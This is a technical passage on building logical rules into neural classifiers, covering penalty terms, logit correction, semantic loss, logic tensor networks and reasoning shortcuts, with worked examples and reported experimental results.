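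In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the network may have compensated for the adjustment. When they trained it with the projection in place, the projected model reached 88.3% accuracy on a set of film-review sentences, but the network alone reached only 85.1%, compared with 87.2% for a network trained without the rule. Compensation would cause such a drop, but their figures do not establish that it did.

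Teacher-student training avoids the cancellation because its loss applies to the student's own output, without the bonus. The teacher is in effect a penalty term. In the running example with $\beta = 2$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the student gives $r$'s label a probability of 62% when the signals conflict, compared with 32% after ordinary training. The student follows the rule by itself once $\pi$ exceeds about 0.32.

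This training has had little effect in practice, although Hu and colleagues reported that the student alone scored 1.6 points higher than the plain network, compared with a gain of 0.7 points from projecting a normally trained network. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, repeated the experiment with 100 random starting points per model because accuracy on this small dataset varies widely from run to run.

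| | All test sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Student alone | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Plain network, projected at prediction time | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Student, projected at prediction time | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Almost all the gain came from the projection at prediction time. The student may have learned little because only 3.5% of the training phrases have the "A but B" structure.

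Ledaguenel and colleagues found something similar for conditioning. They trained networks of several sizes on handwritten digits and on two image collections with a hierarchy of classes. Both uses of conditioning clearly beat ordinary training and a penalty term. Semantic conditioning learned faster than conditioning at inference, but its lead was much smaller by the end of training. The gains over ordinary training were smaller in larger networks but did not disappear. None of these tests included a planted spurious cue, so they show only that prediction-time adjustments enforce a rule well on ordinary data, where the rule and the labels mostly agree.

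### Adding the cue's score in training and removing it in use

The network's compensation, which defeats a bonus for the rule, becomes useful if the developer adjusts the score for the cue instead. In the running example, the developer adds $2.944\,s$ to the network's score during training. The best total score stays the same, and the adjustment supplies the cue's whole contribution, so the network only has to learn $2.197\,r$. After training, the developer removes the adjustment, and the classifier relies on $r$ alone.

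| Adjustment | Log-odds in use | Accuracy in use | Average loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.197\,r + 2.944\,s$ | 50% | 0.790 |
| $2r$, added after training | $4.197\,r + 2.944\,s$ | 90% | 0.546 |
| $2r$, in training and in use | $2.197\,r + 2.944\,s$ | 50% | 0.790 |
| $2r$, in training only | $0.197\,r + 2.944\,s$ | 50% | 1.445 |
| $2.944s$, in training only | $2.197\,r$ | 90% | 0.325 |

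The size of the adjustment need not be exact. If the developer adds $2s$ instead, the network learns the remaining $0.944\,s$ along with $2.197\,r$. It still follows $r$, with an average loss of 0.367. Any factor between 0.747 and 5.141 gives 90% accuracy in use.

*Logit correction* is one method that works this way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, adapted it from a technique for datasets in which some classes are rare. They divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label $y$ and cue value $a$, and add the logarithm of the group's frequency to each class score during training:

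$$\ell = \ln \sum_{y'} e^{\,f_{y'}(x) + \ln \hat P(y', a_x)} - \big(f_y(x) + \ln \hat P(y, a_x)\big)$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the network's score for class $y$, $a_x$ is the cue value of input $x$ and $\hat P$ is an estimated frequency. At prediction time, the classifier uses only $f_y(x)$. In the running example, 47.5% of training examples have a positive label and a positive cue, and 2.5% have a negative label and a positive cue. The correction for a positive cue is therefore $\ln(0.475/0.025) = 2.944$, the same as the adjustment in the last row of the table. Liu and colleagues prove that, if each input has a single cue value, minimising this loss maximises the average of the group accuracies.

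Their method needs no rule or cue labels. It trains another network with a loss that favours easy examples, so that this network comes to rely on the cue. The method then uses this network's predictions as estimates of $a_x$. It also enlarges the rare groups by blending each of their examples with an example of the same label from a common group.

They tested the method on images in which each digit mostly appeared in one colour, with one exception for every 200 typical examples. Ordinary training reached 35.2% accuracy on a test set with balanced groups, and the new method reached 71.3%. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is the cue, accuracy in the worst group rose from 62.9% to 90.5%. A method given the true groups reached 91.4%. The blending accounts for part of these gains. On face images with age as the label and gender as the cue, accuracy on the rare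 group was 56.9% without blending or logit correction, 63.2% with blending alone, 66.5% with logit correction alone and 69.7% with both.

The correction works only if the helper network estimates the right cue. If the helper network relied on $r$ in the running example, the correction would supply $2.197\,r$ in training and the main network would learn $2.944\,s$, which is useless after deployment. This could happen if the rule signal is the easiest one to learn, for instance because the developer has also entered it as a large rule feature. If the rule named the cue, as in "never use colour", the developer could read the cue from each training input and count the groups directly instead of estimating it. The data must also contain some counterexamples, because if the cue matches the label in every training example, its correction is infinite and no method of this kind can separate it from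 the real signal.

### Limits of correcting predictions

Adding a bonus after training does not change the network. The classifier with $2r$ added is as accurate in use as one that relies on $r$ alone, but its average loss is 0.546 instead of 0.325 because the cue still distorts its confidence. No choice of $\beta$ brings the loss below about 0.545. The network's hidden layers also still represent the cue, so anyone who reuses them for another task carries the cue over too.

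The correction also acts only where the rule applies. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, projection raised accuracy on "A but B" sentences by 9.31 points. These sentences make up 11.5% of the test set, so the improvement on them accounts for the entire overall gain of 1.07 points. If the rule in the running example covered only a fifth of cases, and the classifier had only the cue for the rest, accuracy in use would be $0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 58\%$.

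Where the rule does apply, the classifier adopts the rule's errors. Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that conditioning at inference never turns a fully correct prediction into a wrong one, but this holds only if the true labels always satisfy the rule. The signal $r$ is wrong in 10% of cases, and a strong bonus makes the classifier confident in those cases too. With $\beta = 10$, the average loss in use is 1.220, higher than with no adjustment.

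Krishna and colleagues saw this in practice. They asked nine people to rate each "A but B" sentence and found that projection helped mainly with ambiguous ones. On the sentences with the clearest sentiment, it lowered average accuracy. They also tried a network with ELMo, word representations from a pretrained language model. This network had already largely learned the "but" pattern, and projection raised its accuracy on "A but B" sentences only from 86.5% to 87.2%.

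## Rules as penalty terms in the training loss

Unlike a bonus added after training, a penalty term changes the network's weights, because the network is trained to keep both the ordinary loss and the penalty for violating the rule low.

### Three ways to measure a violation

Take again the rule that every shark is a fish, and a network that gives an image a probability of $a = 0.6$ for "shark" and $b = 0.3$ for "fish".

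Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the *semantic loss* as minus the logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule, treating the labels as independent:

$$L_s = -\ln \sum_{y \models \kappa}\; \prod_{i:\,y_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,y_i=0} (1-p_i)$$

The sum runs over all label combinations $y$ that satisfy the rule $\kappa$, and $p_i$ is the network's probability for label $i$. In the example, the permitted combinations have a total probability of 0.58, so the semantic loss is $-\ln 0.58 = 0.545$. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the semantic loss is the only formula, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a short list of axioms. One axiom is that the loss for a rule that requires a single label equals the cross-entropy for that label.

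The sum can have a huge number of terms. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the sum in time proportional to its size. For some rules, however, such a circuit is hard to build.

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum by using a formula, here $1 - a + ab$, which gives the rule a truth degree of 0.58. The penalty is one minus that, or 0.42. In this case the truth degree equals the probability used by the semantic loss, but in general it depends on how the developer writes the rule, and Giunchiglia and colleagues note that one rule has many logically equivalent forms. For example, "not a shark, or both a shark and a fish" means the same as the original. With $u + v - uv$ as the usual formula for "or", its truth degree is $0.4 + 0.18 - 0.072 = 0.508$, so the penalty rises to 0.492, while the semantic loss stays at 0.545.

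A fuzzy penalty can be useless because the rule's truth degree may barely change with the network's predictions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the rule that exactly one class is true. The first had a truth degree of 1 whatever the network predicted, and the second stayed within 0.01 of 1, so the network learned nothing from either.

DL2 (Fischer et al., 2019) builds its penalties from comparisons between numbers. The statement $t \leq t'$ has the penalty $\max(t - t', 0)$, "and" adds two penalties, and "or" multiplies them. The total is zero exactly when the rule holds. The developer first has to translate the rule into comparisons, and different translations can give different penalties. Suppose the classifier assigns probability $a = 0.6$ to "shark" and $b = 0.3$ to "fish". Translating "every shark is a fish" as $a \leq b$ gives a penalty of 0.3, while translating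 it as "$a \leq 0.5$ or $b \geq 0.5$" gives $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$.

| Penalty | Value | Change per unit of $a$ ("shark") | Change per unit of $b$ ("fish") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | 0.545 | +1.21 | −1.03 |
| Fuzzy, $1 - a + ab$ | 0.420 | +0.70 | −0.60 |
| DL2, $a \leq b$ | 0.300 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| DL2, $a \leq 0.5$ or $b \geq 0.5$ | 0.020 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

All four push "shark" down as well as "fish" up. Lowering the antecedent, "shark", makes the rule true without making "fish" more likely, which is known as vacuous satisfaction. Training cannot lower the antecedent when it is a fact about the input, such as how long a patient waited for antibiotics.

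### The running example with a semantic-loss penalty

In the running example the rule demands the label that $r$ indicates, so its semantic loss is minus the logarithm of that label's probability. The loss on one training example becomes

$$-\ln p(y) \;-\; w \ln p(r)$$

where $p(y)$ is the network's probability for the correct label, $p(r)$ its probability for $r$'s label, and $w$ the weight of the penalty. In effect, every example gets a second label, supplied by the rule, that counts $w$ times as much as the real one.

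The rule signal $r$ and the spurious cue $s$ conflict in 14% of training examples, and $r$ is right in 4.5 of those 14 percentage points, which is 9/28 of the conflicts. In these cases the loss is lowest at

$$p(r) = \frac{9/28 + w}{1 + w}$$

This exceeds one half when $w > 5/14 \approx 0.36$. The classifier then follows $r$, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 90% in training and rises from 50% to 90% in use.

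| $w$ | $p(r)$ in conflicts | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in use | Average loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 95% | 50% | 0.790 |
| 0.25 | 46% | 95% | 50% | 0.653 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 90% | 90% | 0.590 |
| 1 | 66% | 90% | 90% | 0.534 |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 90% | 0.500 |
| 10 | 94% | 90% | 90% | 0.545 |

No penalty weight $w$ brings the loss in use much below 0.500, although a classifier that used $r$ alone would reach 0.325. The penalty makes $r$ outweigh the spurious cue $s$, but the classifier still uses $s$. The log-odds are $2.197\,r + 2.944\,s$ without the penalty, $3.25\,r + 2.59\,s$ at $w = 1$ and $4.06\,r + 2.47\,s$ at $w = 3$, so most of the change is in the coefficient of $r$. When the two signals agree, the classifier is still more than 99% confident, but in use it is right in only 90% of those cases.

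A more reliable cue raises the threshold, to 0.83 if the cue is right 99% of the time in training. But the threshold never exceeds 1, because $p(r)$ is always at least $w/(1+w)$. With a weight above 1, the best classifier therefore follows the rule however strongly the labels contradict it. This helps if the data are misleading, but it also means the classifier repeats any errors in the rule.

The calculation assumes that the network can work out $r$ from its inputs. If it can work out only $s$, the penalty has little effect, because the two signals agree in 86% of training examples and the rule's labels therefore usually match $s$ too. The best probability for $s$'s label is then $(0.95 + 0.86\,w)/(1 + w)$, which stays above 0.86 for every $w$, and accuracy in use remains 50%. The developer could fix this by also entering $r$ as a rule feature, so that the network has the signal and the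 penalty makes it give that signal enough weight.

Weights for different penalties are not comparable. With the fuzzy penalty $1 - p(r)$, the threshold weight is $5/7 \approx 0.71$, twice as high as with the semantic loss. A DL2 cost for "$p(r)$ is at least 0.5" has the same threshold, but the cost is zero once $p(r)$ reaches 0.5. However large its weight, the classifier therefore ends up exactly undecided in conflicts. To make the classifier follow the rule, the developer would have to require a higher probability, such as 0.6.

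Some rules specify a trend instead of a label. Seo, Arık and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, use the rule that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease. They run the network on a patient's record and on a copy with slightly higher blood pressure, and penalise any drop in the predicted risk. This kind of penalty would do nothing in the running example. When $s$ is positive, changing $r$ from −1 to +1 already raises the ordinary classifier's probability of the positive label from 68% to 99%, so the trend is correct even though the cue determines the prediction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, require a minimum increase. That minimum would have to exceed about 0.32 to have any effect here, but they set it to 0.01 in their experiments.

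### Choosing the weight

Tuning the penalty weight on held-out data with the same spurious correlation as the training data tends to give too small a weight, just as tuning $\beta$ on such data tends to give no bonus. The developer again has to choose the weight based on trust in the rule or on labelled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used.

Zhang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 1. In one task, they trained a model to predict faults in aircraft braking systems, adding the rule that a fault is likely if subsystems are out of step for longer than a threshold. The penalty is $-\ln p(\text{fault})$ when this condition holds and zero otherwise. The ordinary loss also uses a logarithm, which keeps the two on a similar scale. Adding the rule raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, from 46.5 to 49.0.

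They also tried three rules about heart disease, based on blood pressure, age and body mass. The rules raised accuracy from 56.6% to 68.6% with 0.1% of the training data, but only from 73.07% to 73.18% with all of it. These results show that rules can help when training data is scarce. They are little evidence on whether rules help when the data is misleading, because the training and test records came from the same source.

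For the heart disease rules, a second small network set the weight of each rule for each patient. Zhang and colleagues had to add a term that kept these weights close to values set in advance. Without it, the network gave the largest weight to whichever rule had the smallest penalty. This is a concern with misleading data, where that rule may be the one that agrees with the spurious cue.

A penalty can also lower accuracy on individual labels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path through a small grid, with one yes-or-no label for each connection, and used the semantic loss to penalize invalid paths. The share of predictions that formed a valid path rose from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share with every label correct rose from 5.6% to 28.5%, but the share of individual labels that were correct fell from 85.9% to 83.1%.

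### DeepCTRL: changing a rule's strength after training

With an ordinary penalty, a developer who wants a stronger or weaker rule has to train the network again. DeepCTRL, the system that Seo and colleagues propose, avoids this. It has two encoders, which are sub-networks that turn the input into a list of numbers. One encoder serves the labelled data and the other the rule. A strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the output of the rule encoder, $1-\alpha$ multiplies that of the data encoder, and the rest of the network makes its prediction from both. The same $\alpha$ appears in the loss:

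$$\alpha\, L_{\text{rule}} + \rho\,(1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{task}}$$

Here $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the penalty, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $\rho$ is their ratio before training, which puts them on the same scale. The procedure draws a new $\alpha$ for each batch, usually close to 0 or 1. The network learns to make predictions at many rule strengths, so the user can set $\alpha$ freely after training.

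In the running example, an untrained network that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 on both the labels and the rule, so $\rho = 1$. A strength of $\alpha$ then corresponds to a penalty weight of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. If the network learned the best prediction for every strength, it would follow $r$ once $\alpha$ exceeded $5/19 \approx 0.26$.

Seo and colleagues tested the system on heart disease records under a shift in the data. They called patients "usual" if they had high blood pressure and the disease, or lower blood pressure and no disease, and "unusual" otherwise. They trained the network on a mix of patients for which the blood pressure rule did not help. On that mix, increasing the rule's strength $\alpha$ only raised the error, and a network without the rule had a lower error than the system at every $\alpha$. On a new mix of mostly usual patients, the error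 fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose to 1 and kept falling up to 1.4, outside the range used in training. With fewer usual patients, the error was lowest at an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

To find the best $\alpha$ in this way, the user needs labels from the new setting. Seo and colleagues found a possible substitute in the share of predictions that obey the rule, which can be measured without labels. In another task, their network predicts the motion of a double pendulum, and the rule is that a pendulum with friction never gains energy. On held-out data, the error was lowest at the rule strength where about 60% of predictions obeyed the rule. On the test data, the error was lowest at a different strength, but the share was again about 60%. This worked in a simulation where the rule is a law of physics, and it might not work for a rule with exceptions.

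### Penalties on unlabelled inputs

A penalty depends on the input and the network's output but not on the correct label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. With 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, their penalty, called the semantic loss, raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. The logical rule may not account for much of this gain, because a penalty that simply rewards confident predictions reached 96.3%. When every image was labelled, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

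The rule "exactly one digit" does not specify which digit is right. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the semantic loss pushes the first up and the second down. If a spurious cue has given the wrong class the higher probability, this penalty makes the network more confident in its mistake.

A rule that links the input to the label can do better, especially on unlabelled inputs from the setting of use. Suppose the developer in the running example trains on the labelled data as before but computes the penalty on such inputs. The signals conflict in 50% of them, compared with 14% of the training examples. The best probability for $r$'s label in a conflict is now

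$$p(r) = \frac{0.045 + 0.5\,w}{0.14 + 0.5\,w}$$

and it passes one half at $w = 0.1$ instead of 0.36. The rule needs less weight because the penalty now acts mostly where the cue fails. This works even if the cue matches the label in every training example, a case in which logit correction cannot help. The threshold is then 0.2, compared with 1 if the developer computes the penalty on the training inputs.

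### Logic tensor networks

Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) first proposed logic tensor networks in *Logic Tensor Networks*. These networks treat both the rules and the labelled examples as logical statements, or axioms. They are trained to make a single list of axioms true, rather than to minimise an ordinary loss plus a penalty. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) describe the full framework in *Logic Tensor Networks*.

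For a classifier with two labels, De Santis and colleagues use two data axioms:

$$\forall x_+\; A(x_+) \qquad\qquad \forall x_-\; \neg A(x_-)$$

where $A(x)$ is the network's probability of the positive label, $x_+$ runs over the positive training examples and $x_-$ over the negative ones. The knowledge axioms are the rules, such as the one about antibiotics. Each axiom gets a truth degree from the "for all" formula introduced with truth degrees earlier, which the literature calls *pMeanError*. With $p = 2$ it is one minus the root-mean-square distance of the individual truth degrees from 1.

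The same formula then combines the axioms into one overall satisfaction, and the loss is one minus that satisfaction. If $e_k$ is one minus the truth degree of axiom $k$ and there are $m$ axioms, the loss is

$$L = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Suppose there are four patients and $p = 2$. Two had complications, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The other two had none and get 0.4 and 0.2. The patient given 0.2 is over 60 and waited more than two hours for antibiotics, so the rule predicts complications, which contradicts the label.

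| Axiom | Truth degrees | $e_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.292 |
| Patients without complications | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.316 |
| Antibiotics rule | 1, 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.400 |

The loss is $\sqrt{(0.085 + 0.100 + 0.160)/3} = 0.339$.

For the fourth patient, the label calls for a probability of complications of 0 and the rule calls for 1. If $P$ is this patient's probability of complications, the label contributes $P^2/2$ to the sum and the rule contributes $(1-P)^2/4$. The sum is smallest at $P = 1/3$, which is closer to the label's value. The rule has less influence because its penalty is averaged over all four patients, though it applies to only one of them.

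Badreddine and colleagues provide a *guarded quantifier*, which averages only over the cases that meet a condition. If the developer restricts the rule to patients over 60 who waited more than two hours, its contribution becomes $(1-P)^2$, the best compromise moves to $P = 2/3$, and the classifier follows the rule. Classical logic treats the guarded and unguarded versions as equivalent. The loss above has no explicit weight for the rule, so the rule's strength depends on how it is written, on $p$, and on the number of other axioms.

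### Rules that do not mention the label

The hospital requires staff to review a patient's history before the physical examination. A penalty term for this rule can affect the prediction of complications only through shared hidden layers. For example, if a second output of the same network is trained to predict whether the review came first, training changes the shared layers so that they carry this information, and the output for complications can use it.

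But the final layer can still use the spurious cue. If the shared layers encode both $r$ and $s$, only the loss on the labels determines how the final layer combines them, and the result is again $2.197\,r + 2.944\,s$. At best, the penalty makes $r$ easier to find, as a rule feature would. It could remove $s$ only if the shared layers were too small to encode both. To target the cue directly, a penalty has to measure what the prediction relies on, like the one Stammer and colleagues used for their rule about colour.

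There may also be no shared layers. In describing their method, De Santis and colleagues say that separate neural networks compute the truth of these rules and that their gradients shape the shared representation. In their results, however, they say that they implemented the rules as fixed functions without additional networks. A fixed function of the patient's record has the same value whatever the classifier's weights $\theta$ are. Let $S(\theta)$ be the sum of $e_k^{\,p}$ over the axioms that depend on the weights, and $c$ the same sum over those that don't. Then

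$$L = \Big(\frac{S(\theta) + c}{m}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \nabla L = \frac{1}{pm}\Big(\frac{S(\theta) + c}{m}\Big)^{\frac{1}{p} - 1}\, \nabla S(\theta)$$

The factor in front of $\nabla S(\theta)$ is positive, so the gradient points in the same direction as it would without these rules. The constant $c$ affects only the gradient's length. For instance, if the four-patient example gained a fourth axiom with a fixed truth degree of 0.7, the gradient would shrink to 77% of its former length and the best weights would stay the same.

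Even the change in length matters little in practice, because De Santis and colleagues trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. The factor could still vary between batches, giving some more weight than others. But they excluded records that break these rules from this part of the loss. If all the remaining records have a truth degree of 1, $c$ is zero in every batch and the factor depends only on the number of axioms.

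## How a model can satisfy a rule and still rely on the wrong evidence

Most rules can hold in more than one way, and a penalty term measures only whether a rule holds. Training can therefore bring the penalty close to zero without teaching the classifier to satisfy the rule in the way the developer intended. The network may make the rule's antecedent false, or it may satisfy the rule through intermediate concepts that don't match their names. If the rule mentions only labels, the network can satisfy it while predicting every label from a spurious cue.

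### Making the antecedent false

Take again the truth degree $t = 1 - a + ab$ of the rule that every shark is a fish. With $a = 0.6$ for "shark" and $b = 0.2$ for "fish", the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial a} = -(1-b) = -0.8, \qquad \frac{\partial t}{\partial b} = a = 0.6$$

so lowering "shark" slightly improves the truth degree more than raising "fish" by the same amount.

Training adjusts a network's scores on the log-odds scale, and the probabilities change as a result. On that scale, the gradient for the antecedent is $(1-a)/b$ times as large as the gradient for the consequent. The ratio is 2 here, and it exceeds 1 whenever $a + b < 1$. If the penalty alone moves the two scores, then by the time the truth degree reaches 0.95, "shark" has fallen from 0.60 to 0.09, while "fish" has risen only from 0.20 to 0.46. For a picture of a shark, the network has lost the one label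 it had right and still gets the other wrong. The semantic loss moves the scores along the same path, because in this case it is minus the logarithm of the same truth degree.

If the image is labelled "shark", the ordinary loss counteracts this vacuous satisfaction, so the risk is greatest on unlabelled inputs and for classes with few or no labels.

Training cannot lower the truth value of an antecedent that a program computes from the input. But if a network estimates the antecedent, for example by reading the waiting time for antibiotics from a scanned form, training can change that estimate. To prevent this, the developer would have to block the penalty's gradient at the estimate.

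### An experiment with rotated digits

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, show how strong this effect can be. They removed the labels of all 6s from a training set of handwritten digits and instead supplied the rule that an image shows a 6 if the network classifies it as a 9 after a 180-degree rotation. They then compared several ways of training on this rule, including DeepProbLog, which computes a label's probability by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations that imply it. They also tested the networks on USPS, a digit collection from another source.

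| Method | Accuracy, all digits | 6s on which the rule holds | 6s recognised as 6 | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0% | 75.4% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0% | 48.7% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 78.0% | 0% | 25.6% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 0% | 69.9% |
| Li and colleagues | 98.8% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 80.2% |

Roughly one digit in ten is a 6, so a network that never predicts 6 cannot have an overall accuracy much above 90%. Without the rule, the network classified 72.6% of the rotated 6s as 9s, so it already had most of the evidence it needed to identify 6s. After training with the semantic loss, the network satisfied the rule on 97.0% of the 6s, in every case because it no longer classified the rotated image as a 9.

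The gradient formula suggests why. At the start of training, each of the ten digits has a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient for the antecedent is about $0.9/0.1 = 9$ times as large as the one for the consequent. No labelled image shows a 6, so the ordinary loss then lowers the probability of "6" on every labelled image, which reduces $b$ further.

On the USPS digits, three of the rule-based methods did worse than using no rule. With the semantic loss, the rule held on 98.8% of the USPS 6s, but accuracy across all the digits fell by 26.7 points, more than errors on the 6s alone could account for. A network trained with all labels reached 82.1% accuracy on USPS, only slightly more than the new method.

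Li and colleagues first rewrite the rule as "the rotated image is not a 9, or the image is a 6". Each part has a cost that is zero when the part holds, and the cost of the whole rule is a weighted average:

$$\min_{\tau_1,\,\tau_2}\; \tau_1 S_1 + \tau_2 S_2, \qquad \tau_1 + \tau_2 = 1, \quad \tau_1, \tau_2 \geq 0$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the losses for the two parts. The weights $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, which the paper calls dual variables, represent how the network satisfies the rule. They start equal, and gradient descent adjusts them along with the network.

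Suppose the model gives the rotated image a probability of 0.7 of being a 9 and the original image a probability of 0.1 of being a 6, so that $S_1 = 0.7$ and $S_2 = 0.9$. DL2 multiplies the two costs, which gives a gradient of size 0.9 for the antecedent's probability and 0.7 for the consequent's. With equal weights, both gradients have size 0.5, so the antecedent's is no longer larger.

In the experiment, the weights for 6s gradually moved to their intended values, but the formula does not guarantee this. Once the weights settle, the rule's penalty equals the smaller of $S_1$ and $S_2$, so a false antecedent still brings it to zero. In the example just given, the first update would even shift weight towards "not a 9", because that part has the smaller penalty. Li and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when the rule holds and that a logically stronger rule never has a lower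 penalty, but neither result shows that the network will satisfy the rule in the intended way.

Their method also sets the rule's strength automatically. The loss contains the term $\mu^2/(2\delta^2)$, where $\mu$ is the rule's penalty on an example and $\delta^2$ tracks the average penalty. The weight on $\mu^2$ is 1 when the average penalty is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.05, and a lower limit on $\delta^2$ keeps the weight from exceeding 50. The developer doesn't have to tune a weight, but the rule's strength then depends on how well the network already satisfies the rule, not on how much the developer trusts it relative to the labels.

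The method also did well on the other benchmarks, though by smaller margins:

- **Handwritten formulas.** The rule was that two operators cannot stand next to each other. With labels for 2% of the training data, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.1%, compared with 62.9% for DL2. With labels for 5%, the two methods were almost equal, at 79.5% and 79.3%.
- **Shortest distances in a graph.** The mean squared error fell from 8.90 to 7.09, whereas DL2 raised it to 14.21.
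- **Photographs in 100 classes.** One network's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.0%, compared with 45.3% for DL2. The network without the rule used a different optimiser, which may account for part of the gain.

### Correct labels from misread concepts

Some classifiers first identify intermediate concepts and then use a rule to derive the label from them. If the training data include labels but no concept annotations, the network can learn incorrect concepts that still give the right labels. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that reaches the best possible training loss with concepts that differ from the true ones.

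Their standard example is digit addition. The input is a pair of handwritten digits, the label is their sum, and the network has to work out what each image shows. In one dataset, the training pairs are 0+6, 2+8, 4+6, 4+8, 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9, in either order. Suppose the network reads the digits like this:

| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
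| Network's reading | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The model misreads every digit but gets every training sum right. It reads digits below 5 as 5 too high and all others as 5 too low. Every training pair combines one digit of each kind, so the errors cancel. For example, it reads 4+8 as 9+3, which is also 12. When both digits are below 5, the sum comes out 10 too high, and when both are 5 or higher, it comes out 10 too low. If all hundred ordered pairs were equally common in use, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

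This is only one of many possible misreadings. The network can add any number from 0 to 5 to its readings of 0, 2 and 4 as long as it subtracts the same number from 6 and 8. The odd digits have the same freedom, with 1 and 3 on one side and 5, 7 and 9 on the other. That makes $6 \times 6 = 36$ solutions, of which one is correct. (The paper counts 49, but its own equations allow only 36.)

Misread concepts are particularly dangerous when developers reuse them with different rules. In another example from the paper, a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time. But if developers put the same network into an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also ignore pedestrians in an emergency.

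### What causes reasoning shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts in an idealised setting where the input determines the true concepts and the concepts determine the label. Let $g$ be the true concepts, $\alpha(g)$ the network's reading of them and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into a label. The number of solutions with the best possible training loss is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\,\big]$$

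One of these solutions is intended, and the rest are shortcuts. The formula covers only networks that predict concepts with certainty, and blends of these solutions can add infinitely many more. The count depends on the rule, the concept combinations in the training data, the training loss and the architecture of the network that predicts the concepts.

For example, if the input has three bits and the label records whether the number of 1s is odd, four of the eight combinations have each label. Even if the training data contain all eight, the network can map each combination to the concepts of any of the four with the same label. This allows $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ solutions, so more data cannot solve the problem. Adding a loss term that requires the network to reconstruct the input from its concepts forces it to map different combinations to different concepts, which leaves $4! \times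 4! = 576$ solutions. If the architecture applies the same small network to each bit separately, only the intended solution remains.

Replacing one rule-based loss with another does not prevent these shortcuts. If the network's concepts always give the correct label under the rule, the semantic loss is zero, the truth degree in a logic tensor network is 1 and DeepProbLog gives the correct label a probability of 1, even if the concepts are wrong. In experiments with parity and digit addition, where the training data contained every combination, at least 82.9% of each method's near-optimal runs ended in a shortcut, but none did when the architecture processed each bit or digit separately.

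A reasoning shortcut can therefore arise without a spurious correlation in the data, but gaps in the data create more shortcuts. The network in the even-and-odd example already reads each digit separately, and it still has 35 shortcuts because the training data include only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits.

### Remedies and what they require

Marconato and colleagues tried several remedies on that dataset. Reconstruction requires a second network that rebuilds the image. An entropy term rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often, which is appropriate only if the digits are about equally common. Concept labels require someone to annotate images, and here only the 4s and 9s were labelled. The table gives the F1 score for recognising the digits, in percent.

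| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the networks misread nearly every digit but still had F1 scores between 85.1 and 99.3 for the sums, so the misreadings were hard to detect from the labels.

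Labels for 4 and 9 alone barely helped DeepProbLog and the logic tensor network, though in theory they should have been enough. Reading 4 correctly determines how all the even digits must be read, and reading 9 correctly does the same for the odd ones. Gradient descent may not find the intended solution even when every shortcut has been ruled out in theory.

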